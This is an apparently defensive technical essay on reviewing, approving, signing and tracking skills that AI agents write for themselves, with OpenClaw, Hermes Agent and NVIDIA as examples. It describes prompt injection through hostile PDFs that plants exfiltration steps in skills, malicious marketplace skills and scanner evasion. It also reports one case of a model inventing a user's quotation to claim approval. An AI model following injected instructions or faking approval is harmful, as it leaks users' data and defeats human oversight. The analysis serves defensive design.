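With Workloft's rates (r = 0.9 and f = 0.38) and one harmful skill in 100, about 2% of blocked skills would be harmful. A reviewer would have to look at more than 40 blocked skills to find a harmful one, and might stop reading carefully well before that.

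In an earlier scan at the same firm, SkillSpector marked 15 of 53 skills "do not install", nearly all of them official plugins. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, advised readers never to let the scanner block anything automatically. But by November the firm was using it as a gate, treating a block as a sign that a person should look at the skill.

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. Between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills failed, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. Five scanners all examined the same 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner and only 33 by all five.

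Holzbauer and colleagues then had a language model compare a sample of 2,887 flagged skills with the GitHub projects they came from. A skill that handles passwords, for example, makes more sense in a project for managing accounts. Only 15 of the sampled skills, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

This probably overstates how many of the alarms were false. A flagged skill could be harmful even if it fits its project, since an attacker can write both the skill and the project. Two researchers checked a random sample by hand and judged all 18 available projects benign, but 18 is too few to rule out a substantial minority of harmful ones. Still, the study shows convincingly that a scanner's alarm is weak evidence of malice when nobody has looked at the context.

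A self-written skill has no surrounding project to compare it with. The closest equivalent is the task that led the agent to write it, which is available only if the harness records where the skill came from. With that record, an automatic check could test whether the user's request explains why the invoice skill needs an outside address.

Some false alarms are predictable. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for research agents, identifies one that recurs throughout the library. A pattern scanner can flag a skill that reads its own access key and sends it to the service the key belongs to, because this looks much like theft. If the manifest named that service, a checker could raise the alarm only when the key was being sent somewhere else.

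### Accuracy and coverage

A scanner's accuracy matters only for the artifacts it examines. Its coverage is the share of new artifacts on which it runs at all. If harmful artifacts are equally common among those it examines and those it skips, then

share of harmful artifacts caught = coverage × recall

A scanner that runs only on downloaded skills misses every harmful skill the agent writes itself, however accurate it is. Hermes Agent scans only downloads by default. When Lin and colleagues tested skills the agent wrote itself, it saved 40 harmful skills in 40 scenarios. This result doesn't measure the scanner's accuracy, because the scanner didn't check those skills.

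False alarms lead people to turn scanners off. Nous Research explains in the Hermes manual that the scanner for self-written skills is off by default because it too often flagged legitimate work, such as a skill that mentions an access key. If the user turns it on and it flags a skill, Hermes shows the scanner's reason and asks whether to save the skill. This seems a better response to false alarms than skipping the check, as long as the questions don't become too frequent.

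Hermes can run a second scanner, made by NVIDIA, on downloaded skills, but Nous Research notes that Hermes silently skips this scan if the user hasn't installed the scanner. A harness should record "not scanned" as a separate result so that nobody mistakes a skipped scan for a clean one.

### When a check should run

A gate can check a skill when the agent writes it, when a session loads it, or each time the agent uses it. Different information is available at each point.

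When an agent writes a skill, the harness still has the conversation and documents that led to it. A reviewer or model can ask why each step is there, and the agent can fix problems before anything depends on the skill. This is also the best time for slow checks such as a trial run, because the harness needs to run them only once per version. But these checks can't cover every later use. For example, the tool for removing personal details in Shao and colleagues' study worked on customer data but failed on medical records.

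A check at loading covers every file in the folder, however it got there, and catches content that has changed since the first review. Hermes, for example, scans skills that come with a software project before making them available. It stores each result under the skill's content hash and scans again only if the content changes, so most sessions need just a quick comparison. The stored result should also expire when the scanner gets new rules or the skill gets wider permissions, since either could change the verdict on an unchanged file.

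Loading is also the first point at which the harness has a list of the skills the agent will use together. Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination, and the same can be true of skills. For example, if one skill reads the firm's ledger and another posts summaries online, together they could leak financial data. Combinations are difficult to check, though. In the library that *Scientific Agent Skills* describes, a scanner raised 449 findings against groups of skills, and one of those findings treated nearly every skill that reads data as a possible part of a leak.

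Each time a tool is used, the harness can check the actual file, address or amount involved. According to Nous Research, Hermes compares every command with a list of dangerous patterns before running it, and the user has to approve any command that matches. A scheduled job may have no user present, so the manual's sample settings refuse such commands there. These checks have to be fast because they run so often. Like other checks on tool calls, they don't cover what a script does once it has started, so a sandbox is needed for that.

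## Human approval before a new tool is used

A review gate can also leave the decision to a person. The owner can say whether the firm wants its agent to email suppliers, which no scanner can determine. Approval protects the firm only if it is clear what the owner agreed to and the harness prevents the skill from doing anything else.

### What an approval has to fix

Suppose the invoice agent finishes its skill, the harness displays the prompt "Allow invoice-filing?", and the owner approves. A week later the agent rewrites the ledger script, and the harness loads the new version under the old approval. In effect, the owner's approval covers any instructions the agent later saves under that name.

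To mean more than that, an approval has to fix four things:

- the exact content, meaning one version of every file in the skill's folder
- the privileges the skill will receive when it runs
- who may decide, since a colleague who can approve a new template may have no right to give an agent the firm's email account
- what happens when the content or the privileges change

The harness can store the first three as a record (h, P, u), where h is the content hash, P the approved permissions and u the person who approved them. It may then run a skill with content c and permissions Q only if

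hash(c) = h, Q ⊆ P, and u was entitled to grant P

If the agent changes one line of the script, the hash no longer matches and the harness has to ask for approval again. It also has to ask if the skill requests email access that wasn't approved, even if the files are unchanged. The approval records have to be stored where the agent can't modify them, or it could write its own approvals.

A skill's behavior can change even when its files don't. A script may download part of its code each time it runs, so an owner who approves it is also trusting whoever controls the download. A reviewer can refuse such skills. A skill may also behave differently after the user switches models, because the new model may not interpret the instructions the same way. Narrow permissions limit what any model can do with those instructions, whereas a stricter hash wouldn't help.

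### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever writes a change can't also approve it. Firms commonly apply it to payments, so the clerk who enters a payment can't also release it.

An agent that writes a skill and then applies it breaks this rule, however many steps the harness puts in between. The agent might notice a mistake when it reviews the draft. But if a hostile PDF shaped the draft, the PDF may still be in the context window during the review and could influence that too.

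A fresh copy of the model wouldn't have the PDF in view. When OpenClaw shortens an oversized skill, it uses a separate model call in this way to compare the new text with the old, rule by rule. If problems remain after one repair, OpenClaw leaves the skill unchanged. This is a sensible quality check, but it doesn't amount to approval of new privileges, because the fresh copy has no more authority to grant them than the original.

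If the user reads the draft and types "apply it", the user has made the decision and the agent only carries it out. This satisfies the approval rule as long as the harness can confirm that the user wrote those words. In the Claude Fable 5.1 case, the model supplied a quotation the user had never written.

GitHub adopted a strict version of the rule when it launched its coding agent in May 2025. The agent submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project. If the project requires an approval, it must come from someone other than the developer who asked for the work. Automated workflows, such as test runs, also don't run until someone with write access allows them. This permission matters because a workflow may run the new code, possibly with access to the project's passwords, before anyone has accepted it.

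GitHub's rule in effect treats the person who assigned the work as a co-author. A one-person firm can't follow it, because the owner both requests the invoice skill and approves it. The owner can still catch the agent's mistakes in review, but no second person checks for mistakes the owner has made.

### OpenClaw's Skill Workshop

Skill Workshop is the part of OpenClaw that manages skills the agent writes. For much of 2026 it treated each new skill, and each change to an existing one, as a proposal:

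1. The agent saved its draft as PROPOSAL.md, together with any scripts or templates. An active skill has to be in a file named SKILL.md, so the draft had no effect.
2. If the draft was an update, OpenClaw stored a hash of the live skill it would replace. If anyone changed the live skill in the meantime, the proposal became "stale" and nobody could apply it.
3. The user could read the draft and its files in a control panel, and ask the agent to revise them.
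4. To apply the proposal, OpenClaw scanned it again, saved the information needed to restore the old version, and only then wrote SKILL.md. According to OpenClaw's *How Skill Workshop works*, critical findings stopped this step but warnings didn't.
5. The user could instead reject the proposal, or quarantine it if it looked dangerous. Either decision closed it, and the live skill stayed as it was.

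The stored hash in the second step guards against overwriting someone else's edit. An approval also needs a hash of the draft, so that the agent can't change the text between the user's review and the decision. OpenClaw's release 2026.8.1 tied each decision to the exact revision the user had reviewed. The release's notes on skills, *v2026.8.1*, list the requirement for a new review among the bug fixes, so earlier versions presumably didn't always enforce it.

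OpenClaw could also show an approval prompt when the agent itself tried to apply a proposal. According to OpenClaw's July documentation, the prompt included the proposal's identifier, the skill's name and description, the number of supporting files and the size of the text, but not the instructions. The description could be at most 160 bytes long, and the instructions up to 40,000 bytes, or roughly 6,000 words. A user who read only the prompt therefore relied on a one-sentence summary by the author of the change. The user could open the full draft, but the prompt didn't list the privileges the skill would have.

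OpenClaw's *Chat and CLI authoring* explains that if the user didn't answer the prompt before it expired, the proposal stayed pending and nothing changed. This was a good default, because a harness that treated silence as consent would approve the most proposals when its user was too busy to review them.

### How OpenClaw's default changed

Over the summer of 2026, OpenClaw's default changed from asking the user first to letting the agent proceed. Except for the release date, the dates in the table are days on which the official documentation described each default, so the change may have happened somewhat earlier.

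| 2026 | Learning in the background | When the agent applies its own skill |
|---|---|---|
| May 24 | Off, in an experimental plugin | Asks the user |
| May 31 and June 24 | Off | Asks the user |
| July 15 | Off | Doesn't ask |
| Release 2026.8.1 | On for new installations | Doesn't ask |
| September 9 | On | Doesn't ask |
| November 27 and 28 | On | Has no separate step, because changes take effect at once |

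In May, OpenClaw recommended starting with approval and advised against automatic changes when the agent works on untrusted input, when a broad team shares the skills, or when the model often handles hostile web pages or email. The invoice agent reads files from outsiders all day, so this advice would have ruled out automatic changes for it. Documentation from May 31 and June 24 shows that the approval prompt was still the default when the feature was built into the product.

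The notes for release 2026.8.1 describe the prompts it removed as "redundant". A prompt is redundant when the user has just told the agent to apply a proposal, because the user has already made the decision. But the new default also removed the prompt for cases where the agent decides to apply a proposal unasked, when the prompt would be the only point at which a person decides.

The background reviewer, a separate run of the model that looks for lessons in finished work, was more limited at first. According to the July version of OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, it could draft one proposal but couldn't apply it, and the draft stayed pending until an operator applied it. However, the main agent could also apply pending proposals, and by default it could do so without an approval prompt, so a person didn't necessarily make the decision.

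By September the background reviewer could edit the agent's own skills directly. These edits skipped the proposal scanner and left no saved copy to restore, and OpenClaw's *Self-learning and approval settings* advised users to rely on backups. Turning the approval prompt back on did not affect these edits, because they never became proposals. An unofficial OpenClaw guide points out that a user who wanted to review everything had to change two settings.

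According to the same guide, the proposal system ended with a test release on October 15. Upgrading to that release switched off background learning for users who had chosen to review proposals. OpenClaw has since brought back a review mode in a different form.

As of late November, a new skill still needs no approval by default, though saved versions and a scanner check have closed two of the gaps that existed in September. Background learning also cannot change skills the user wrote or installed, only those the agent wrote.

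In the optional review mode, the background reviewer saves complete drafts, and the user can compare each one with the live skill before applying it. Skills that the user asks the agent to write skip this review and take effect at once. OpenClaw doesn't notify the user about waiting drafts, so the user has to remember to check for them.

Under the default, the user can object only after a change is made. The control panel shows a notice with an undo button when a background review changes a skill, but notices in messaging apps are off by default, and Slack never gets one. Someone who talks to the agent only through a messaging app may not learn that a skill has changed. Undoing a change restores only the skill, so if the invoice agent has already emailed a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the stranger still has them.

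The background review is also a weak substitute for an independent reviewer. According to the November version of OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, the review runs on a copy of the conversation with one instruction added at the end. It can't send messages or run commands, and most reviews change nothing. But if a hostile PDF was in the conversation, the model that decides what to learn may see it.

### Hermes Agent's two approvals

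According to the October 2026 manual, Hermes Agent's approval gate for self-written skills was still off by default. Nous Research suggests turning it on for small models that misjudge what they have learned, for secure environments, or for users who just want to see what the agent learns.

With the gate on, Hermes holds every change the agent makes through its skill tool, whether it comes from a conversation or from the background review. This includes deletions and edits to supporting files. The held changes survive a restart. The user can list them with one-line summaries, view the full difference between the old and new text, and approve or reject them.

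This pins down what the user is approving better than a yes-or-no prompt would, since the user can see every changed line. Messaging apps show only part of a long comparison, though, so Nous Research tells users to read it in full on the command line or in the saved file. Hermes also lets the user approve all waiting changes with one command, which is convenient after a careful reading but also makes it easy to approve changes unread. Because the gate covers the skill tool, it protects the folder only if the agent can't write there by other means.

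Hermes uses a different approval for skills that come with a software project. It loads them only after the user has marked the project as trusted, and the user does this once per project. Scheduled jobs follow the same decision and can't mark a project as trusted themselves.

Here the user approves a source, not specific content. Anyone who can later change the project can change its skills without needing the user's approval again. While the agent works in that project, the project's skills also take priority over the user's own skills of the same name, so a later update could override the user's invoice-filing skill without changing the user's copy. Hermes rescans changed skills and blocks those its scanner rates dangerous, but a scan can't determine whether the user would have agreed to the change.

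A user who trusts the project's maintainers as much as their own staff may find this reasonable. It would be safer to let the trust decision cover instructions, but ask the user again when an update adds a script or needs a new permission.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Approvals help only if people pay attention to them. In their paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. They argue that people are likely to approve broad increases in authority because they want to get on with their work.

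That may well be true, but the 93% figure doesn't show it. Most requests from a working agent are probably harmless, and a careful person approves harmless requests. Let b be the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of harmful requests the user refuses, and f the share of harmless requests the user refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − bd − (1 − b)f

If one request in 100 is harmful, very different users can arrive at similar rates:

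| User | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| Catches every harmful request but is overcautious | 100% | 6.1% | 93% |
| Refuses 7% of requests at random | 7% | 7% | 93% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The overcautious user and the random user approve requests at the same rate, but the overcautious user stops every harmful request, while the random user approves 93% of them. The user who makes no mistakes has a higher approval rate than either.

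To measure how carefully people review changes, researchers would have to mix known harmful changes into ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones participants stop while busy with a task of their own. Lin and colleagues' test of OpenClaw's queue had no human reviewer. The security researchers who inspected EVOLVE's guard tools were assigned only to look for weaknesses, so they may have looked much more closely than someone trying to get an invoice filed.

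Permission prompts also differ from skill reviews. A prompt usually concerns a single action, such as deleting a file, and the user often knows the reason for it. A skill may contain pages of instructions for situations that haven't come up yet. The vendor's figure therefore can't be applied to skills, which people might refuse more often because the change is permanent, or less often because they don't want to read the instructions.

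The information shown to the reviewer probably matters as much as the reviewer's diligence. A step such as "Send a copy to the archive address" looks like ordinary office procedure, but if the harness also shows that the step came from a supplier's PDF, the reviewer has an obvious reason to refuse it. OpenClaw's drafts include the agent's reason for the change, which helps with honest mistakes. But a misled agent will give a misleading reason, so the harness, rather than the agent, should record the source of each step.

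### Whether every skill needs approval

When OpenClaw introduced the proposal system in June, it argued for reviewing every skill because a bad skill can become part of how the agent does all its later work, whereas a user can ignore one bad answer. This also applies to skills with no new permissions. If the invoice skill tells the agent to enter Swiss francs as dollars, it will corrupt the ledger without exceeding its permissions.

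An agent that has to ask about every lesson doesn't save its user much effort. Agents learn in small steps, such as a corrected file path or a better order for two checks, and the user would have to decide on each one. Until then, the agent keeps repeating a mistake it has already worked out how to avoid. OpenClaw allows 50 drafts to wait for each agent, and once the queue is full, background reviews save nothing new, so a user who falls behind has in practice turned that kind of learning off. If the user approves everything just to clear the queue, approval still delays the agent but no longer protects the user.

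Each argument seems right for the cases it is based on. Reviewing a corrected file path isn't worth the effort, particularly if the user can undo the correction. But a person should decide every request for access to email. The agent can't judge such a request impartially, because whatever led it to ask for access also shapes its view of whether the access is justified. Some of what it could do with email also can't be undone.

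### Asking only when authority grows

A harness could act on this distinction by applying Progent's rule for policy updates to a skill's effective authority. It would ask the user only if

E(new) ⊄ E(old)

that is, if the new version could do anything the old one couldn't. A new skill has no old version, so the harness would compare it with what the user has already granted for that kind of task.

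| Change to the invoice skill | Authority | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Check for duplicate invoice numbers first | Same | Save it and allow undo |
| Stop reading last year's folder | Smaller | Save it and allow undo |
| Look up suppliers' addresses online | Larger | Ask |
| Write totals in a different column | Same | Save it, though a mistake would damage the ledger |

Requiring approval only for changes that expand permissions could remove most of the approval requests. Only 6% of updates in Progent's tests were expansions, but those updates changed policies during a task, so the share for edits to skills may be quite different.

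A rule that requires approval only when an edit expands a skill's authority does not work unless the harness enforces permissions. Most skills today run with the agent's full privileges, so no edit can expand their authority. Without a sandbox, the harness would therefore never ask for approval under this rule.

The case in the last row of the table is harder to prevent because the harm requires no new permissions. The harness could ask a person for approval when any skill requests one of a few sensitive actions, such as a payment to a new account. A weekly check of the ledger's totals would probably catch more problems than a review of the skill's text.

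A proposal called elastic least privilege would reduce the number of questions further. The owner sets in advance a small baseline of authority that the agent normally holds, and a wider limit within which it can borrow more without asking each time. Borrowed authority expires. Borrowing also draws on a budget that refills over time, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, such as changing who has access. When the budget runs out, the owner gets one combined request instead of a series of prompts. If the agent keeps needing the same extra authority for good reasons, the owner can add it to the baseline.

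Some combinations are off limits whatever the budget. One rule forbids a session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that reaches outside or changes something. The price of further authority rises as a session approaches the forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the three properties the session already has, the multiplier is

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the system refuses a third. The properties stay with the session even after the agent gives up the access that introduced them, because the agent may still retain what it read.

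This rule is so strict that it would stop the invoice agent from doing its ordinary job. The agent reads suppliers' PDFs, which are untrusted, and it reads and writes a ledger that the firm would probably call sensitive. The system forbids that combination. The firm could get around this by having a separate trusted program check for duplicates and add the row, so that the agent never reads the ledger.

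Nobody has yet tested how well the scheme works, and Parkinson and colleagues present it as a research agenda. The weights are also a matter of judgment. Still, the scheme has an advantage over ordinary prompts, which rarely reflect how much authority the agent already has or how often it has asked.

The scheme discards a session's properties when the session ends, on the assumption that its context and memory disappear too. That assumption fails when agents write skills, because a saved skill can carry a hostile PDF's influence into a later session, which would start with no record of the first session's properties. The harness would have to save those properties with the skill, much as Biba's low-water-mark rule passes on a low integrity level.

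## What a code signature proves about an agent-written tool

An approval record protects the owner only if the agent can't rewrite it. Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature that ties exact content to the holder of a key. It can protect a record or a whole skill, even in a folder the agent can write to. Software companies have signed programs since the 1990s, and in May 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA announced signed agent skills.

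### From a hash to a signature

Suppose the owner has reviewed invoice-filing and wants to sign it. The signing program takes four steps:

1. It computes a content hash of each file. With the common SHA-256 function, the hash always has 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash.
2. It writes a list of every file's path and hash.
3. It combines the list with the owner's private key, a secret number, to produce the signature.
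4. It saves the list and the signature with the skill.

With the hashes shortened, the list could look like this:

```
SKILL.md             3f9a...c21e
scripts/add_row.py   b07d...48aa
```

To verify the skill, the harness needs the owner's public key, which belongs to the private key but doesn't reveal it. For a list m and signature s, the harness accepts the skill only if

Verify(public key, m, s) = true, and hash(file) matches m for every file

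If the agent changes a line of the ledger script, the script's hash no longer matches the one on the signed list. The agent can write a new list, but it can't sign it without the private key. The verifier also has to look for files that aren't on the list.

Hashes alone are sometimes enough. Seal, a scheme described on samy-blog, records the hash of every file in a plugin when the user reviews it and checks the files against those hashes before the agent loads the plugin. It uses no keys. If the invoice agent and its skills stay on one computer, a list of hashes that the agent can't edit protects the owner about as well as a signature. A signature becomes more useful when the skill moves to a colleague's machine or a public collection, where the new user has no trusted list to compare it with.

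### Unchanged, signed and safe

A user who sees a "verified" badge might believe three things about the skill:

- Its content is unchanged since someone signed it.
- The holder of a certain key signed it.
- It is safe to run.

A valid signature shows only which key signed a skill and that the skill hasn't changed since. Verification compares keys and hashes and doesn't check what the skill does. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* states, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." If an invoice-filing skill already sent each bill to an outside address when its owner signed it, the signature is valid, and verification fails if someone later removes that step.

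Even the claim about the key depends on two facts outside the formula, that the user knows whose key it is and that nobody else has used it. A participant in a 2022 discussion on the mailing list for Git, the version-control system, made a similar point about hashes (archived at public-inbox). Once someone has chosen a hash, the source of the files matters little compared with how that person checked them before choosing it.

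### Who holds the key

The same valid signature can mean quite different things, depending on who made it and when:

| Signer | What a later reader learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, when it saves the skill | This installation probably wrote the skill, which hasn't changed since | Whether hostile text shaped it |
| The harness, after an automatic check | This version passed that check | Any danger the check can't detect |
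| A person, after review | That person accepted this version | How carefully the person read it |

An agent's signature on its own work gives the least assurance. If a supplier's PDF led the agent to add a harmful step, the agent signs that step along with the rest. The signature can still expose later tampering by a program without access to the key. But malware running under the user's account can probably use any key the agent can use.

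A harness can keep its private key in a separate process that the agent can't read. But if the harness signs whatever the agent submits, the agent can still use the key without reading it. The harness should scan the same files it signs and include the scanner's name, version and result in the signed record, so that a later reader knows what "passed" meant.

A person can keep their signing key on a small hardware device that signs only when someone presses a button. This prevents the agent from signing on its own, though the owner still relies on the computer's screen to see what the device is about to sign. If the key is unlocked on the computer where the agent runs, the agent may be able to sign in the owner's name. A later reader couldn't distinguish that signature from one the owner made after reviewing the tool.

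The signature should cover the whole approval record, including the permissions. The harness also needs to record which version is current, because the signature on the old version of the ledger script stays valid after the owner fixes a bug and signs a new version.

### Signed skills from NVIDIA

NVIDIA describes its signatures for skills as a public experiment. They use a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) designed for AI models. As NVIDIA explains in an article on signing models, the format lists the hash of every file and applies one signature to the whole list. For a skill, the signature is in a separate file and covers the instructions and reference documents as well as the scripts.

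Signing comes near the end of the publishing process. According to NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, a scanner first checks the skill for security problems, then agents try tasks with and without it to measure whether it helps. The publisher also completes a "skill card" listing the skill's owner, license, intended use and known risks. NVIDIA's *Release Checklist* tells publishers to sign the exact folder that passed review and to verify the published copy before announcing it.

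This order is sensible, but the signature has limits. It covers the whole folder, while the security scan skips some parts, so a signed file may not have been scanned. NVIDIA also tells users to download the certificate containing its public key from the same GitHub repository as the skills. Someone who took over that repository could replace the skills, signatures and certificate together. Users are safer if they get the certificate once from a separate source and keep it.

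The sample commands in NVIDIA's announcement accept unsigned extra files, but for production its documentation recommends the strict setting, which rejects them. If an agent that modifies its skills, such as Hermes Agent, added a script to a signed skill, the skill would pass verification with the sample commands but fail with the strict setting.

Installation can also separate a skill from its signature. According to Nous Research, when Hermes installs a skill from GitHub, it copies SKILL.md and the files it refers to in certain subfolders. The installed copy may therefore lack the signature file, in which case the user has to verify the original download. Hermes also scans skills from NVIDIA's repository more leniently than community skills, based on their source rather than their signatures. This still relies on trust in the publisher's repository, which signatures were supposed to make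 less necessary.

### What OWASP recommends

OWASP wants platforms to reject unsigned skills and unsigned updates. It also recommends linking each published skill to a verified signing identity and having marketplaces keep a transparency log, a public record of every skill they publish, update or delete. These would be large changes. Before the malicious campaign of early 2026, a publisher on OpenClaw's marketplace needed only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account.

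A verified identity could help a marketplace respond to an attack. *"Do Not Mention This to the User"*, a 2026 study cited by OWASP, confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 and traced 54.1% of the malicious ones to a single cluster of publishers. If those publishers had been forced to use one verified identity, the marketplace could have blocked all their skills at once. But they would have had a strong incentive to obtain several identities, so the 54.1% figure probably overstates how much this would help.

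An attacker who replaces a skill can also replace the public key, signature and content hash in OWASP's proposed manifest, so a harness needs a separate way to verify which key belongs to the author. A file also can't easily contain a hash of itself, so the format would need an exact rule for which lines to exclude when computing the hash. NVIDIA avoids this problem by keeping the signature in a separate file.

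Neither NVIDIA's list of skill-card contents nor OWASP's format includes a field for the model that wrote the skill or for the documents the model had read.

### When nobody checks the bytes

A harness can pin a plugin by recording the hash of one approved version, so that later changes to the plugin have no effect. In September 2026, researchers at Air Security reported that four coding agents recorded these pins without checking that the installed code matched them (Constantin, *Plugin4Shell*, 2026). Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that OpenAI's change was in the public changelog, but Anthropic's release notes didn't mention the fix, and neither company appeared to have issued an advisory.

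A check on the right files can also miss content stored elsewhere. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in June 2026, the same company showed a skill could pass review while relying on a web page whose content changed afterward.

A signature therefore protects only the bytes it covers, and only if the harness verifies the files it is about to use. For invoice-filing, the author could copy any necessary web page into the skill's folder so that the signature covers it too.

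The harness also needs a rule for failed checks. When the hash of a plugin update differs from the stored one, OpenClaw warns the user and asks whether to continue, according to its *fix(security): harden npm plugin and hook install integrity flow*. Automated runs can skip the question, so a scheduled job would be safer if it refused the update.

### Recording how a skill was made

A provenance record can answer some of the questions a signature leaves open. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF framework, defines such records for ordinary software. A build service compiles a program and signs a statement, called an attestation, about how it did so. The main fields could be adapted to a skill:

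| Field | Ordinary program | Invoice skill |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of the finished program | Hash of the skill's file list |
| Builder | The build service | The harness and its version |
| External parameters | The source code and options requested | The user's request |
| Resolved dependencies | Compilers and libraries | The model, the PDFs it had read and any earlier version of the skill |

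A separate attestation could name the reviewer and the permissions that person approved. A reader would then learn that the model wrote the skill after reading four invoices, and that the owner approved the skill but did not grant it email access. If one of those invoices later turned out to be malicious, the firm could search for every skill the agent wrote after reading it.

SLSA's levels are also relevant to who should write the provenance record. Build Level 1 requires the record to exist, Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and Level 3 requires that service to keep its signing keys away from user-defined build steps. An agent writing a skill is like one of those build steps, so it shouldn't hold the key or fill in the record. A harness on the owner's laptop isn't a hosted service and wouldn't meet Level 2 as written, but it could still keep the key and the record out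 of the agent's control.

Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, reduces the danger of stolen keys. The signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The signing program creates a new key, uses it and discards it, and a public log records the event. This would suit an agent that writes many skills, because no long-lived key sits on its computer. But the agent needs its own identity, because if it signs through the owner's login, the log will show the owner's name on skills the owner never read. Some firms also may not want a public record of when their agents write skills.

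These records are less informative for a skill than for a compiled program. Some software projects can repeat a build from the same inputs and get an identical file, which lets an outsider test whether the record is true. But an agent that reads the same PDFs twice will probably write two different skills. A provider may also change a hosted model without renaming it. And a list of inputs doesn't show which document led to which instruction, so a reviewer may have to read all the documents.

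### Malware with valid signatures

Attackers have long abused ordinary code signing. On Windows, a certificate authority checks a company's identity and issues a certificate linking the company's name to its public key. If attackers steal the matching private key, they can sign malware in the company's name. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and became public in 2010, used driver files signed with keys stolen from the hardware companies Realtek and JMicron.

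*Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) analyzed about 356,000 suspicious Windows programs from 2006 to 2015. Of the signed programs, 88% to 95% were potentially unwanted programs such as adware, and the rest were malware. Certificate authorities had revoked 17% of the certificates used for malware. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraş, 2017) examined 325 malware samples that carried signatures. The signatures on 189 of them were valid, and the attackers had used 111 certificates, of which authorities had revoked 27.

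Certificate authorities were also slow to revoke abused certificates. *The Broken Shield* (2018), by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, found an average delay of 171 days after the signed malware appeared. Windows can still accept a program signed before the certificate's revocation date, so an authority that sets this date too late leaves some of the malware trusted.

None of these figures gives the share of signed programs that are malicious, which may well be small. Signing also seems to deter some attackers, since little of the signed material was malware. The studies do show that a malicious program can have a valid signature, and that a system for withdrawing trust can fail for months.

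Revocation would be at least as hard for skills as it was on Windows. A harness would have to check for revoked keys whenever it loads a skill, including on computers that are rarely online. If revocation took as long as it did on Windows, a skill that ran once a day would run about 171 times before its key was revoked. Even after the harness stops loading the skill, anything the skill wrote into the agent's memory or other skills remains.

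### Tools that build tools

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a deeper limit in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates human-readable source code into a program the computer can run. An altered compiler could add a secret password to the Unix login program, even though the login program's source code was clean. It could also recognize its own source code and add the same alterations to every new version of itself, so someone could then read the source code of both the compiler and the login program and find nothing wrong.

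A signature wouldn't help here. The developer could sign the compiler and the login program with a well-guarded key, and both signatures would be valid. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Users don't create self-authored skills either, because a model writes them using instructions and documents that the user may never have read.

An agent may have a skill that it uses to write other skills and to update itself. Suppose a hostile document altered that skill so that everything it produced, including later versions of itself, sent copies of files to an outside address. If the owner found the problem in the invoice-filing skill, deleted that skill and asked for a new version, the new version would also send out copies. The owner would have to trace the problem to the skill-writing skill, which would be much easier with a provenance record that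 listed it as an input.

The danger is less hidden than in Thompson's example, because the step appears in the text of each new skill, where a careful reviewer can find it. The language model is more like Thompson's compiler, because nobody can check its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, for a hidden tendency the way a programmer checks source code.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a defense for compilers in which a second, independent compiler processes the same source code and the developer compares the final results byte for byte. Two language models would word the same skill differently, so a byte comparison wouldn't work. A harness could instead compare the permissions, commands and outside addresses in the two versions. An address that appears in only one version would deserve attention, though a hostile PDF read by both models could affect both versions.

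### Frequent edits and unsigned context

Code signing works well for a skill that a person reviews, signs and then leaves unchanged. The harness can verify the signature each time it loads the skill, as it would for any other program, and the owner can share the skill with the signature attached.

Agents often change the skills they write, whereas a software company might sign a few releases a year after testing each one. If an agent has 20 skills and edits each once a week, the owner would get 1,040 signature requests a year. The owner could let the harness sign routine edits and keep a personal key for edits that expand permissions, but most signatures would then show only that a skill had passed an automatic check. For a script that the agent uses once and deletes, a signature adds almost nothing, and a sandbox is a better use of effort.

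Prose causes a different problem. A signature that covered only the scripts would miss a new sentence in SKILL.md telling the agent to send the ledger to a supplier. Signing the whole folder, as NVIDIA does, closes that gap. But the agent's behavior depends on more than the folder:

behavior = f(skill, model, context)

The signature covers only the skill, so the agent's behavior can still change if the user switches models or if a note in its memory gives a new, outside address for the invoice archive. An ordinary program also depends on its inputs, but its code determines what those inputs can do. When a model reads a signed instruction next to an unsigned note, it may follow either one. Even after verifying every file in invoice-filing, the harness still has to block the connection to the outside address.
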